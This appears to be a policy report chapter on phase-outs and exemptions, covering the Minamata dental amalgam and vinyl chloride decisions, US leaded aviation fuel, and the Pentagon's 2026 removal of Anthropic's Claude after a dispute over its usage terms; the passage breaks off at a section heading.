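| Zero Mercury Working Group | End amalgam in 2030 | Alternatives are available and cost-effective |
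| United Kingdom, Iran, Singapore | Concerned about the proposal | Cost to national dental programmes |
| India | Concerned about the proposal | Alternatives are expensive and their quality control is poor |
| FDI | Keep the phase-down, with no end date before 2035 | Poor patients could lose access to treatment |

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Conference of the Parties to the Minamata Convention* (2025) reports the government positions. FDI stated its own in *Sixth Conference of the Parties to the Minamata Convention* (2025), noting that 2.5 billion people have tooth decay and that many countries leave dental care out of universal health coverage.

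The 2030 date had wide support, including from the EU, Brazil, Australia and the WHO. The United States also backed it, reversing its earlier position. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, asked in a video address why governments called mercury dangerous in batteries and make-up but acceptable in fillings.

A smaller group negotiated all week. On the second day, *Minamata COP-6 Highlights* (Ripley, Laurens and colleagues, 2025) reported that delegates were stuck on whether the phase-out date should be 2030 or 2034 and whether to allow exceptions. In the end, all but two Parties wanted 2030; one held out for 2034 and the other wanted no date. The Bulletin does not name the two. Global Health NOW reported that Britain, Iran and India had all opposed 2030, but this is not enough to identify them.

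The government that wanted no date eventually gave way, but another insisted on 2034 until the others accepted it. That one government's insistence gave everyone four more years of manufacture and trade.

The Bulletin's closing analysis differs slightly, attributing the 2034 date to "several developed countries" that had been slow to introduce alternatives. Perhaps the others were content to let one country argue for it. A delegate told the Bulletin that the issue for developed countries was not science but "immense administrative work and access to alternatives in rural regions". If the delegate was right, the delay mostly helped unprepared health systems, since many of their dentists already had substitutes that worked.

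In *COP6 decision on dental amalgam secures an equity-focused, patient-centred approach* (2025), FDI and a dental research association claimed credit for both the later date and the exception. FDI had asked for 2035 at the earliest and came very close to getting it. Still, the exception repeats wording the Parties had adopted in 2022 for children and pregnant women, and negotiators may simply have reused it.

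The final decision did not include the proposal on government insurance.

### What the exception permits

After 2034, Parties may not allow anyone to make, import or export amalgam except for uses "considered necessary by the dental practitioner based on the needs of the patient". This exemption is almost entirely user-judged. No panel reviews the dentist's decision, and the wording does not mention alternatives, so the dentist does not have to show that they are unavailable.

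The treaty also sets no cap on the number of fillings dentists may place under the exception, and no end date for it. The Parties will review the need for the exception at their twelfth meeting. They have been meeting about every two years and will hold their seventh meeting in June 2027, so the review should come around 2037. If they cannot agree at that meeting, the exception continues.

They may also have little evidence to review. The same decision ends reporting on the phase-down measures for countries bound by the 2034 ban, unless they have a temporary exemption. The secretariat is rewriting the reporting form and could ask how many amalgam fillings dentists still place. Without that question, nobody outside a country would know whether its dentists use the exception rarely or often.

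How often dentists use amalgam under the exception will depend partly on what counts as a patient's "needs". Some needs are medical, as when a patient cannot keep still long enough for a composite filling or is allergic to its ingredients. FDI reads the exception more broadly, as protecting access where alternatives "are not yet available or viable". On that reading, a dentist could consider amalgam necessary for a patient who cannot afford anything else, which might describe most patients in a poor country.

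The exception is also hard to apply to trade, because factories must make amalgam capsules and importers must order them before a dentist decides whether a particular patient needs one. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol solved this problem for CFC inhalers by approving a quantity in advance. The amalgam decision leaves each government to estimate how much amalgam dentists will judge necessary.

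### What happened after national bans

Sweden has had an exception for longer than most countries and reports how often dentists use it. The figures below come from Norrbäck and colleagues:

| Year | What Sweden did | Amalgam use at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | A health agency proposed ending its use by 1997 | 30% of new fillings in children, 32% in adults |
| 1995 | State and county councils agreed to end it for children | 1.5% in children, 15% in adults |
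| 1999 | Parliament withdrew insurance support for amalgam | Declining |
| 2009 | General ban on mercury, with some exemptions | Very low |
| 2018 | General exemptions withdrawn; single exceptions still possible | One filling in 2017, none in 2018 |

The 1.5 percent figure for children may be too low, because an investigation described in the same plan found that dentists still often repaired children's teeth with amalgam after the agreement. But the overall decline is clear. Sweden's *2025 Full Reports of the Minamata Convention on Mercury* (2025) confirms that the 2017 filling was the last one under the medical exception.

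Sweden's experience seems encouraging for the 2034 exception, but its circumstances differed in two important ways. Swedish dentists had nearly abandoned amalgam before the ban, partly because the insurance stopped supporting amalgam fillings in 1999. Those fillings had carried a lower fee, but without the support patients paid about the same for either material. Swedish dentists also could not grant themselves an exception. According to an answer to the Danish Parliament, the Swedish Chemicals Agency had to approve it, and the dentist then had to notify the National Board of Health and Welfare.

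The switch to composite caused a bigger allergy problem than expected, partly because manufacturers gave too little information about the ingredients. The Chemicals Agency responded with inspections to make manufacturers improve this information.

Norway banned amalgam in January 2008 as part of a general ban on mercury in products. Dentists could still use it for special indications, but this exemption expired after three years, on 31 December 2010. The government had pressed dentists to use less amalgam before the ban.

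Norway and Sweden show that a rich country with good dental care can manage almost entirely without amalgam. Under the 2034 exception, the dentist alone decides whether to use amalgam, and it may still be cheaper than the alternatives. Neither Norway nor Sweden had both of these conditions together.

The EU's ban of January 2025 covers all 27 member states, some of which still used amalgam routinely. It lets a dentist use amalgam when strictly necessary for the patient's specific medical needs. This exception is narrower than the treaty's, since a low income would be hard to describe as a medical need. Member states whose public insurance relied on amalgam for poorer patients could delay the ban until 30 June 2026. With that delay over, the number of amalgam fillings that European dentists still consider strictly necessary will be the best available guide to the global exception.

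About 50 countries, including the EU's members, have phased out amalgam. Tanzania, Uganda and Gabon have banned it, and Mozambique has stopped using it in public programmes. These African examples weaken the claim that only rich countries can switch, though a ban is presumably easier where dentists place few fillings.

Payment rules may matter more than the wording of the exception. If a health service pays the same fee for either material, dentists have a reason to find amalgam necessary, because composite fillings take longer. Britain bans amalgam only for patients under 15 and for pregnant or breastfeeding women, so it still has to make most of this adjustment. Sweden removed amalgam's financial advantage ten years before banning it. The proposal on government insurance might have had a similar effect elsewhere.

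### Vinyl chloride: a ban that waits for a finding

At the same meeting, the Parties failed to start phasing out a much larger use of mercury, the production of vinyl chloride. Vinyl chloride is the raw material for PVC, the plastic in pipes and window frames. Most of the world makes vinyl chloride from ethylene, without mercury, but China makes a lot of it from acetylene, which reacts with hydrogen chloride over a catalyst containing mercury chloride. The Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG COP6 Statement on VCM* (2025) calls vinyl chloride production the largest remaining intentional industrial use of mercury.

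In the Minamata Convention's *Information on the economic and technical feasibility of mercury-free catalyst* (2025), China says its plants use no more than 49.14 grams of mercury per unit of product, and Switzerland puts the capacity of Chinese acetylene-based plants at over 22 million tonnes a year. If the unit is a tonne, those plants could use around 1,000 tonnes of mercury a year at full capacity, more than 25 times the total in Swedish teeth.

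The treaty prohibits this use, but the ban has no fixed date. The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/5* (2025) restates that the ban begins five years after the Parties establish that mercury-free catalysts "based on existing processes" are technically and economically feasible. The EU, Norway and the United States proposed making that finding in November 2025, which would have ended the use in 2030.

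China refused. Three of its companies were already running large plants on gold catalysts, with a combined capacity of 1.1 million tonnes a year, but it argued that this did not settle the matter for the rest of the industry:

- Gold catalysts need drier gas and higher temperatures, so most plants would have to rebuild equipment, at a cost of more than 10 billion yuan.
- A tonne of gold costs about 500 times as much as a tonne of mercury, and 15 to 20 percent of the gold may be lost over the catalyst's life. Nobody had yet recovered used catalyst on a large scale.
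- Copper catalysts wear out too soon and can catch fire when workers unload them. The world trades only about 30 tonnes of ruthenium a year, far too little for the industry.

Switzerland replied that mercury-free production was feasible and economically competitive. It cited two Chinese companies that had completed the switch by the end of 2023. Their capacities match those of two of the three plants in China's submission, so the two governments probably drew opposite conclusions from the same factories.

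According to the Minamata Convention's *Consideration of the feasibility of mercury-free alternatives for manufacturing vinyl chloride monomer* (2025), the United States and others also pointed to production from ethylene. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the question under the treaty concerns new catalysts for existing processes, and a plant built for acetylene cannot switch to ethylene by changing its catalyst.

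The technical objection is hard to sustain when plants of this size are running. The economic objection is stronger, and the UN agency that ran trials in China also reported difficulties with gold and copper. But China estimates that rebuilding would require a one-time expense of only about 450 yuan per tonne of annual capacity. China says there would be additional costs that cannot yet be calculated. That may be true, but the same reasoning could be used to postpone a finding for as long as companies have little incentive to switch.

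The Council of the European Union's *Sixth meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP6)* (2025) attributes the failure to "persistent opposition of China". The Zero Mercury Working Group's *ZMWG summary and considerations on the outcome of COP 6* adds that China was the only Party to reject the evidence on feasibility and asked for a report on how to judge it. By the Bulletin's count, 70 Chinese plants that still used mercury had a stake in the outcome.

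Applicants for CFC exemptions had to show that substitutes were lacking, whereas for vinyl chloride the other Parties must establish that substitutes exist. The country with nearly all the plants can withhold its agreement, and the use continues in the meantime without an exemption.

The Parties will return to the question in June 2027. A finding then would move the end date to 2032, also the deadline for Parties to close their mercury mines. Much of the mercury for vinyl chloride comes from those mines, so supply may run short whatever the Parties decide about catalysts. GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Ecology and Environment* (2026) reported in January that Chinese officials had promised to speed up the industry's move away from mercury.

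### Five more years for three countries

The treaty originally set 2020 as the end date for many mercury products, but a Party could register a five-year exemption and then ask the other Parties to extend it. At the 2025 meeting, Bangladesh, India and Thailand became the first to request an extension.

Their reasons had more to do with readiness than with necessity. Bangladesh said it lacked up-to-date market data or affordable alternatives. Thailand wanted time to build up its capacity to replace the products, and India said the phase-out needed longer to reach rural and remote areas. The products, as the Zero Mercury Working Group lists them, were mostly ordinary ones:

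| Country | Products still allowed |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh (imports only) | Batteries; switches and relays; pesticides, biocides and antiseptics; high-pressure mercury lamps |
| India | Antiseptics; measuring devices; switches and relays; high-pressure mercury lamps |
| Thailand | Switches and relays; several types of fluorescent lamp; high-pressure mercury lamps; measuring devices |

The three governments made little effort to argue that a mercury antiseptic was essential in 2025, a claim that would be difficult to defend. Their extensions, which the treaty calls exemptions, are effectively delays, like the extra years that developing countries received to phase out CFCs.

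The African Group argued that the requests failed the treaty's criteria and belonged with its compliance committee. Switzerland and Uruguay agreed. IPEN objected that countries had had more than enough time and that some had received money for the phase-out. The Natural Resources Defense Council warned against setting a bad precedent.

The Parties nevertheless granted all three requests, after two of the countries had supplied further information. The exemptions last until 2030, according to the Council of the European Union. In return, the African Group obtained a procedure for future requests, which must reach the secretariat at least two months before the meeting and justify each product separately.

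The Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025) also confirmed that every other registered exemption from the 2020 product phase-out dates would expire after 31 December 2025, and that no country could register a new one. The treaty already contained that deadline, so the remaining exemptions ended without a vote. Exemptions for industrial processes are separate, and IPEN counted six countries with process exemptions registered until 2030.

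## Lead in aviation fuel

The 1996 US federal ban on leaded gasoline covered road vehicles but not aircraft, so no panel examined which flights were necessary or whether another fuel would work. The government never ruled that leaded aviation fuel was essential. Nearly all of the country's roughly 170,000 active piston-engine aircraft, mainly small propeller planes, still burn leaded fuel, and a 2024 law requires most airports that sell it to keep selling it. Airliners burn jet fuel, which contains no lead.

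### Octane, knock and lead

In a piston engine, a spark lights a mixture of fuel and air, and the hot gas pushes the piston down. The National Academies' *Options for Reducing Lead Emissions from Piston-Engine Aircraft* (2021), a study that Congress requested, gives a standard formula for the power of a four-stroke engine:

P = N × V × p / 120

Here N is the engine speed in revolutions per minute, V is the volume the pistons sweep, and p is the average effective pressure on them. Dividing by 120 converts minutes to seconds and allows for each cylinder firing only once every two revolutions. For example, a 5.9-litre engine turning at 2,700 revolutions per minute, with p about ten times atmospheric pressure, produces roughly 133 kilowatts (178 horsepower). To get a fifth more power at the same speed, the designer must raise the pressure by a fifth or build a bigger, heavier engine.

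Higher pressure makes knock more likely. Normally a flame spreads smoothly from the spark, but in knock, too much heat and pressure make the remaining fuel explode all at once. The shock can break critical engine parts. A fuel's octane number measures how well it resists knock.

Tetraethyl lead, an additive that came into use in the 1920s, effectively raises the octane of gasoline. The standard aviation gasoline, 100LL ("100 octane, low lead"), contains between 0.28 and 0.56 grams of lead per litre, which raises its octane number from about 94 to 100. Lead also reduces wear on engine valves. But it fouls spark plugs, and the chemical that refiners add to clear the deposits produces an acid that can corrode the engine.

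A pilot who loses power just after take-off may have only seconds to find somewhere to land. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore approves each type of aircraft and engine for particular fuels, and pilots may use only those. A new fuel needs evidence for thousands of combinations of engine and airframe, in a fleet where the average single-engine plane is nearly 50 years old.

### A ban that stopped at the road

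The EPA began reducing lead in gasoline in 1973, and soon afterwards required filling stations to offer an unleaded grade because lead damaged the catalytic converters in newer cars. When the ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996, leaded fuel made up only 0.6 percent of gasoline sales, according to EESI (2016), an environmental policy institute.

After airlines switched to jets in the 1960s, the market for aviation gasoline became too small to support several grades. By 1972, a single grade, 100LL, had replaced four leaded grades. Every piston aircraft could use it, so each airport needed only one tank. Many planes that had flown on 80 or 91 octane now burned a fuel made for engines that needed higher octane.

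*Table 4-46: Estimated National Emissions of Lead*, a federal data series, begins with about 172,000 tons of lead a year from highway vehicles and 1,400 from aircraft. (These and later figures are in US tons of 907 kilograms.) Its latest figures are 20 tons from highway vehicles and 550 from aircraft. The remaining aircraft emissions are about 0.3 percent of the combined starting total, a smaller share than the 1 percent of world CFC production that went into inhalers.

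Aircraft have become the largest source of lead emissions in the United States because almost all other users of leaded fuel have stopped using it. Aircraft accounted for 57 percent of lead emissions in 2008 and about 70 percent in 2017, according to the EPA's inventory for that year.

No safe level of lead in the blood is known, and even low exposure is linked to poorer cognitive performance in children. People near airports can breathe in lead particles or swallow them with dust and soil, where lead from past flights remains. Concentrations can be highest where pilots test their engines at high power before take-off. Mechanics are also exposed and may carry lead home.

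Studies in North Carolina, Michigan and California have found higher blood lead levels in children who live close to airports where aircraft use leaded fuel. These comparisons cannot fully rule out other sources of lead, such as old paint, but the known routes of exposure suggest that aircraft probably contribute.

Applying an essential-use test to leaded aviation fuel would have required judging what the flights were for. The National Academies cite a 2019 survey in which pilot training made up 40 percent of the hours flown by piston aircraft, personal and recreational flying 39 percent, and business travel 8 percent. The rest included air taxis, crop spraying, firefighting and medical flights. The European Commission's 2024 criteria normally exclude leisure, so personal and recreational flying would probably fail the test whether or not a substitute fuel was available.

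Alaska would have a much stronger claim to an exemption. More than 80 percent of its communities have no long-distance road access, and small aircraft are often the only year-round transport for people and cargo.

### Most of the aircraft, but less of the fuel

Swift Fuels, an Indiana company, makes a 94-octane unleaded fuel called UL94. The company says it can serve over 70 percent of the US piston fleet, according to the National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026). In 2011, the FAA examined nearly 2,700 certificate data sheets and put the share at 57 percent. A 2021 study raised it to 68 percent because Swift argued that many aircraft certified only for 100LL have engines that would run on 94 octane.

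The other aircraft, which include many of the fleet's working planes, need 100 octane. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) estimated in 2010 that they use up to 70 percent of all 100LL. If so, they each burn, on average, three to five times as much fuel as an aircraft that could use UL94.

The National Academies calculated what partial substitution would remove, starting from emissions of 468 tons of lead a year:

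| Change | Lead removed (tons a year) | Lead left (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| UL94 in every aircraft able to use it, if all aircraft burned equal amounts | 267–318 | 150–201 |
| UL94 in the same aircraft, if they burn only 30% of the fuel | 140 | 328 |
| A lower-lead fuel, 100VLL, in every aircraft | 92 | 376 |
| UL94 where possible and 100VLL elsewhere | 205 | 263 |

By AOPA's estimate, about two-thirds of the aircraft could stop using leaded fuel, but 70 percent of the lead would remain. The baseline of 468 tons may be too high because it assumes that all 100LL contains the maximum amount of lead. Using the average from tested samples would lower the baseline to 393 tons without changing the percentages.

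The 70 percent estimate is less certain. Walsh (2026) reports in *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* that Swift claims aircraft approved for its newer fuel burn about 56 percent of US 100LL. According to the FAA's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), these same aircraft were already approved for UL94. If Swift is right, UL94 could remove about 262 tons of lead a year, almost twice the earlier estimate.

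Swift has a commercial reason to prefer a high figure, while AOPA represents owners who depend on leaded fuel. The true share is probably above 30 percent, because training aircraft make up a tenth of the fleet but fly 40 percent of the hours, and at least some common trainers, such as later versions of the Cessna 172, can use the lower-octane fuel. Even if Swift's figure is right, 44 percent of the lead would remain.

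An airport that wants to sell UL94 alongside 100LL needs a second storage and dispensing system, which costs more than $100,000. The National Academies thought this was probably prohibitive for thousands of small airports. An airport with only one tank has to stock the fuel that every customer can use, so all aircraft refueling there burn leaded fuel even though only a minority need it. By contrast, patients who needed CFC inhalers did not force anyone else to use CFCs.

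The lower-lead fuel in the table, 100VLL ("very low lead"), avoids the storage problem. It has the same octane as 100LL and a maximum lead content about 20 percent lower, and it requires no new tanks or changes to aircraft. The FAA accepted it for the whole fleet in 2011, but refiners do not produce it. The 2021 study suggests that they have little reason to pay for more expensive ingredients and work to tighter tolerances.

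Using 100VLL for fifteen years would have prevented about 1,380 tons of lead emissions, at 92 tons a year. That is nearly three years of emissions at the 2021 study's baseline. No rule required refiners to meet the 100VLL lead limit, which some might have struggled to meet.

### Three candidates at 100 octane

A fuel that could replace 100LL everywhere would solve most of these problems, but the FAA has concluded that such a "drop-in" fuel is not feasible. One obstacle is the written standard for 100LL, which sets a minimum lead content that no unleaded fuel can meet. The US military's standard for firefighting foam created a similar difficulty by requiring fluorinated chemistry. The lead requirement is not the only obstacle to replacing 100LL. An industry research council evaluated 279 experimental fuels and found none that matched it in every respect.

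Three unleaded fuels now come close enough to compete:

| | G100UL | 100R | UL100 (formerly UL100E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | General Aviation Modifications (GAMI) | Swift Fuels | LyondellBasell and VP Racing |
| Aircraft covered in 2026 | All certified spark-ignition engines and nearly all airplanes, but not yet helicopters | Over 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframe models, mostly less demanding ones | None yet |
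| Approval route | Supplemental type certificate | Supplemental type certificate, with fleet authorisation also under way | Fleet authorisation, expected in spring 2027 |
| Specification | GAMI's own | Industry production standard, 2025 | Industry test standard, 2025 |
| Availability | Four US airports | On sale in the US and Europe | Supplied for testing |

A supplemental type certificate is FAA permission to change an approved design. The developer shows that its fuel is safe in listed engines and airframes, keeps the test data, and usually sells the certificate to aircraft owners. The FAA does not check whether the fuel suits pipelines, trucks and storage tanks.

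Congress created the other route, fleet authorisation, in 2018. The FAA leads the testing, which also covers materials in the supply chain. The fuel must have a production standard from ASTM International, an industry standards body. Owners do not have to buy a certificate under this route. Under either route, a mechanic generally has to update the fuel label, flight manual and logbook of an ordinary certified aircraft. Some aircraft may also need new pistons, different ignition timing or other modifications.

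The FAA's *Building an Unleaded Future by 2030* records that the unleaded fuel G100UL received broad approval in September 2022. Nearly four years later, four airports sold it, and GAMI's producers had made just over a million gallons, less than 1 percent of what the US fleet burns in a year.

Distributors and airports are hesitant about G100UL partly because it has no ASTM standard. A standard would give them independent review and make it easier to judge their liability. Some users have also reported damage. In June 2024 the aircraft maker Cirrus warned that the fuel could degrade the sealant in its tanks, and a California mechanic later found in his own tests that it harmed paint and made some rubber seals swell. GAMI recommends seals made of other materials. The FAA says several factors may have contributed to the sealant damage and that the cause remains hard to establish.

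Switching to a lower-octane unleaded fuel may also cause problems. In 2023 the University of North Dakota reported valve wear in engines running on UL94. The engine manufacturer, Lycoming, found that the fuel might contribute to the wear under some conditions.

Swift's 100R made the most progress in 2026. In July the FAA greatly extended the list of approved models, but the aircraft approved so far are mainly ones that do not need 100-octane fuel. 100R still lacks approval for high-performance engines that need the detonation protection of 100LL (AIN, 2026). Swift expects to cover the high-performance models by early 2028.

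The EU's aviation safety agency accepted the expanded approvals for Swift 100R in October. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe*, reports that they cover about 70 percent of the aircraft types the FAA has approved, and that eight airports in Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium sell the fuel. One distributor there charges slightly less for it than for 100LL.

Unleaded aviation fuel has usually cost more than leaded fuel in the United States. In July 2024, unleaded UL94 cost an average of 68 cents a gallon more than leaded 100LL at airports selling both, according to the National Academies. The difference ranged from $2.82 more at Sebring in Florida to $1.50 less at Santa Monica, where 100LL was expensive. Some airports subsidise unleaded fuel, and nobody yet knows what the 100-octane unleaded fuels will cost at full production.

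Mixing fuels could be a larger problem than price, because pilots often top up a partly full tank at another airport. Each developer supports, or intends to support, mixing its fuel with 100LL. GAMI earlier said G100UL could also mix with Swift's fuels, while Swift advised against it. By July 2026, according to the FAA, no developer supported mixing its fuel with a competing unleaded fuel.

If different regions choose different fuels, a pilot could land with half a tank of one and find only another on sale. The FAA is testing mixtures of the fuels. Until it has results, an airport that chooses a fuel risks choosing one that visiting aircraft cannot use.

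### A deadline for lead and a duty to sell it

Under US law, if the EPA finds that a pollutant from aircraft endangers public health, the FAA must set fuel standards to control or eliminate it. According to the EPA's notice *Lead Emissions from Piston-Engine Aircraft Using Leaded Aviation Gasoline*, Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, petitioned the agency about leaded aviation fuel in 2006. The EPA did not issue its finding of danger until October 2023.

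The finding did not ban anything. It obliges the FAA to write a rule, but the statute gives no deadline for doing so. Congress added a goal in 2024, directing the FAA to help eliminate leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030 without harming the safe and efficient operation of the fleet. The plan that the FAA published in July 2026 extends the date for Alaska to the end of 2032, in line with the extra time Congress allowed:

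| Phase | Main work | Intended end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve and compare the three fuels; test mixtures | Spring 2027 |
| 2 | Gain experience at more airports; begin writing the federal rule | Mid-to-late 2028 |
| 3 | Switch the rest of the country, except Alaska | End of 2030 |
| 4 | Switch Alaska | End of 2032 |

Under the same 2024 law, airports that accept federal grants and had the leaded fuel 100LL at any time in 2022 may not restrict its sale before the end of 2030, unless a qualifying substitute becomes available there first. The FAA must have authorised the substitute for nearly all piston aircraft and engines, and the substitute must meet an industry consensus standard or another standard that the FAA considers appropriate. An airport that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $5,000 a day.

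In 2026 G100UL was widely approved but lacked an industry standard. 100R had one but was not widely approved. The FAA could in principle accept GAMI's own specification for G100UL. Instead, the FAA (2026) announced that it was enforcing the duty to sell 100LL until safe alternatives for the whole fleet were widely and locally accessible.

Airports' duty to sell leaded fuel expires at the end of 2030, but the fuel itself will stay lawful under federal rules unless the FAA completes its rulemaking. The agency accepts that eliminating 100LL will require federal regulation.

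The schedule leaves little room for delay. The supply chain outside Alaska holds 9 to 18 months' worth of 100LL, so producers would have to stop supplying the states outside Alaska between mid-2029 and early 2030 for pilots to use it up by the end of 2030. If most of the estimated 175,000 active aircraft need changes in the two years after phase 2, mechanics will have to process about 7,000 a month.

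Ryan (2026) writes in *Final Unleaded Plan Answers Some Questions, But Puts Off Others* that the final plan for unleaded aviation fuel still does not define how many airports or how much production would make a fuel "available". The FAA intends to publish a fuller schedule in late 2027.

Many remote places in Alaska have a single tank and receive fuel once a year, in summer. Emptying that tank for a new fuel could ground essential flights, so the FAA is considering a one-time allowance to blend leaded and unleaded fuel. Neither the FAA nor the EPA may restrict 100LL in the state until the end of 2032, or until six months after the FAA finds that a suitable replacement is widely on sale there.

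### Earlier action in California and Europe

Santa Clara County, California, stopped selling leaded fuel at its two airports, Reid-Hillview and San Martin, in January 2022 without waiting for a national phase-out date. It sold unleaded UL94 instead, and aircraft that needed 100 octane had to refuel elsewhere. In October 2024, G100UL, an unleaded fuel with broad approval, went on sale at Reid-Hillview. Because of the county's ban, it did not have to compete with leaded 100LL there.

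AOPA asked the FAA to rule against the ban, and in March 2025 the agency found that the ban violated the conditions of federal airport grants, according to the news archive of EAGLE, a joint initiative of the FAA and the aviation and fuel industries.

Campaigners lost another case that June, when a California judge refused to make fuel companies sell G100UL. The Center for Environmental Health, an advocacy group, had sought the order under a 2014 settlement that required the companies to offer the least-leaded fuel commercially available. The FAA had approved G100UL for nearly every airplane, but the judge evidently did not think that made it commercially available, citing the lack of industry consensus and of an ASTM standard. Three months later, Swift obtained a production standard for 100R, which could weaken that objection for aircraft approved to use it.

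A California law signed in September 2024 bans the sale of leaded aviation fuel from 1 January 2031. Bills with earlier dates failed in New Mexico and Washington, according to the National Academies. Colorado offers tax credits to aircraft owners and grants to airports that switch to unleaded fuel.

The EU controls leaded aviation fuel through its additive, tetraethyl lead, which is on the REACH authorisation list. Since 1 May 2025, companies in the EU have needed permission to use the additive, for instance to blend it into fuel. They must justify continued use, and any permission is reviewed periodically. In the United States, airports that want to stop supplying leaded fuel must show that a replacement meets the legal conditions.

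### Has protecting the supply slowed the substitutes?

The FAA and pilots' groups argue that an early ban could cause accidents, because an aircraft might take on fuel with too little octane or an unleaded fuel might damage an untested part. In July 2026, the FAA's deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, said the agency would not follow an arbitrary date unless it could ensure that the replacement was safe (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap*). The agency also emphasised that its plan was not a list of required actions, according to AOPA's *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*.

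Reports of damaged seals and worn valves support this caution, as does the continued lack of a widely accepted substitute for leaded fuel in some engines. The National Academies also rejected restrictions on high-performance aircraft because many important services depend on these aircraft.

Critics reply that delay also harms people. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, objected in March 2026 that the FAA's draft plan ignored the real-world effects of missing the 2030 date. A related criticism is that guaranteed sales of 100LL discourage investment in its replacements. A new fuel must compete with a product that every aircraft can already use and that most airports are not allowed to stop selling. The FAA's own plan partly supports this criticism, since the agency expects airports and suppliers to keep selling 100LL until a competitive alternative exists or regulation forbids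 it. Refiners also want evidence that a new fuel will be accepted before they commit to production, which can take more than two years to start.

The duty to sell 100LL explains at most part of the delay. It dates only from 2024, when the FAA had already been looking for an unleaded fuel for about three decades. Technical difficulties and the small market also contributed. But the law probably slows the last stage, because it prevents airports from creating demand for unleaded fuel as Santa Clara did, by ending 100LL sales.

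The safety argument justifies keeping a 100-octane fuel for engines that would knock without it, but it does not explain why the government never required 100VLL or why most airports with many low-octane trainers still lack a second tank. The FAA can help pay for such tanks, and money spent at busy training airports would probably remove more lead than the same amount spread across quiet ones.

In the summer of 2026, 212 US airports sold an unleaded aviation gasoline, compared with about 3,200 selling 100LL. But the supply of 100LL is fragile because a single company provides the US market with tetraethyl lead, its lead additive, and has indicated that it will eventually stop. The FAA warns that the remaining sources might include China. If the additive runs out before airports have switched to unleaded fuel, their duty to sell 100LL will not keep high-performance aircraft flying.

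## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In February 2026, on the eve of a war with Iran, the US government ordered that Claude, an AI system its armed forces relied on, be removed within six months. It did not set rules for exemptions until a week later. Congress had taken the opposite approach with leaded aviation fuel, which it protected by requiring airports to keep selling it.

Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions and carry out tasks. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, no other AI company had models on the Pentagon's classified systems when the removal began. The military used Claude mainly to sift intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns faster than an analyst could. Mark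 Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn describes Claude as more like a chatbot sitting on top of other software. It did not control weapons, but losing it overnight in the middle of a war could have endangered lives, so this was a critical use of AI.

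### The dispute

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which software selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department replied that a supplier must not restrict the lawful use of a critical capability, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*. When talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products are at risk of sabotage or manipulation. Anthropic is the first American company known to have received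 it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, describes defense secretary Pete Hegseth's meeting with Anthropic on 24 February. Hegseth said he would designate the company a risk if it did not accept his terms by 27 February. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The department was therefore prepared, within one week, to call the same supplier either essential or a risk. Its choice followed from a failed contract negotiation, and nobody first reviewed which military tasks needed Claude.

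### A deadline that moved

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months. Civilian agencies moved fast. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had no Anthropic models left by the end of the following week.

The military's deadline then slipped twice, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026):

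| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces a six-month limit | 27 August |
| 6 March | First memo from the department's chief information officer, allowing 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | Second memo, again allowing 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | None reported |
| 9 July | The Air Force's research laboratory writes to its contractors | 1 September, for those contractors |

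The second memo repeated the first almost word for word but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Breaking Defense reports no explanation for the change. A likely reason is that the California court had temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March, while leaving the department free to move to other suppliers. Without the phrase, the department could treat the removal as an ordinary change of supplier. The memo also restarted the 180-day period, which gave everyone 27 more days without requiring anyone to show a need for them. This was in effect a short delay like the one developing countries received for CFCs, and it was separate from the exemptions.

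Paperwork took up much of the time. The Air Force took seven weeks after the second memo to write an order less than a page long. Contractors who first heard from the research laboratory in July had 54 days to find and remove every Anthropic product.

Even finding them was difficult, because a contractor may unknowingly use software from another company that relies on Claude. Hegseth at first forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the department later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single model. Trade associations, however, told the California court that contracts had been terminated and that members had had to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

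On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, and BBC News Mundo carried the story in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) noted that this was more than a month after Hegseth's original deadline and that nobody had explained why. The Korean news site iNews24, also drawing on the BBC, attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. But the announcement came only six days after the deadline in the April memo, and the department may have stopped using the tools before announcing it.

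### The exemption clause

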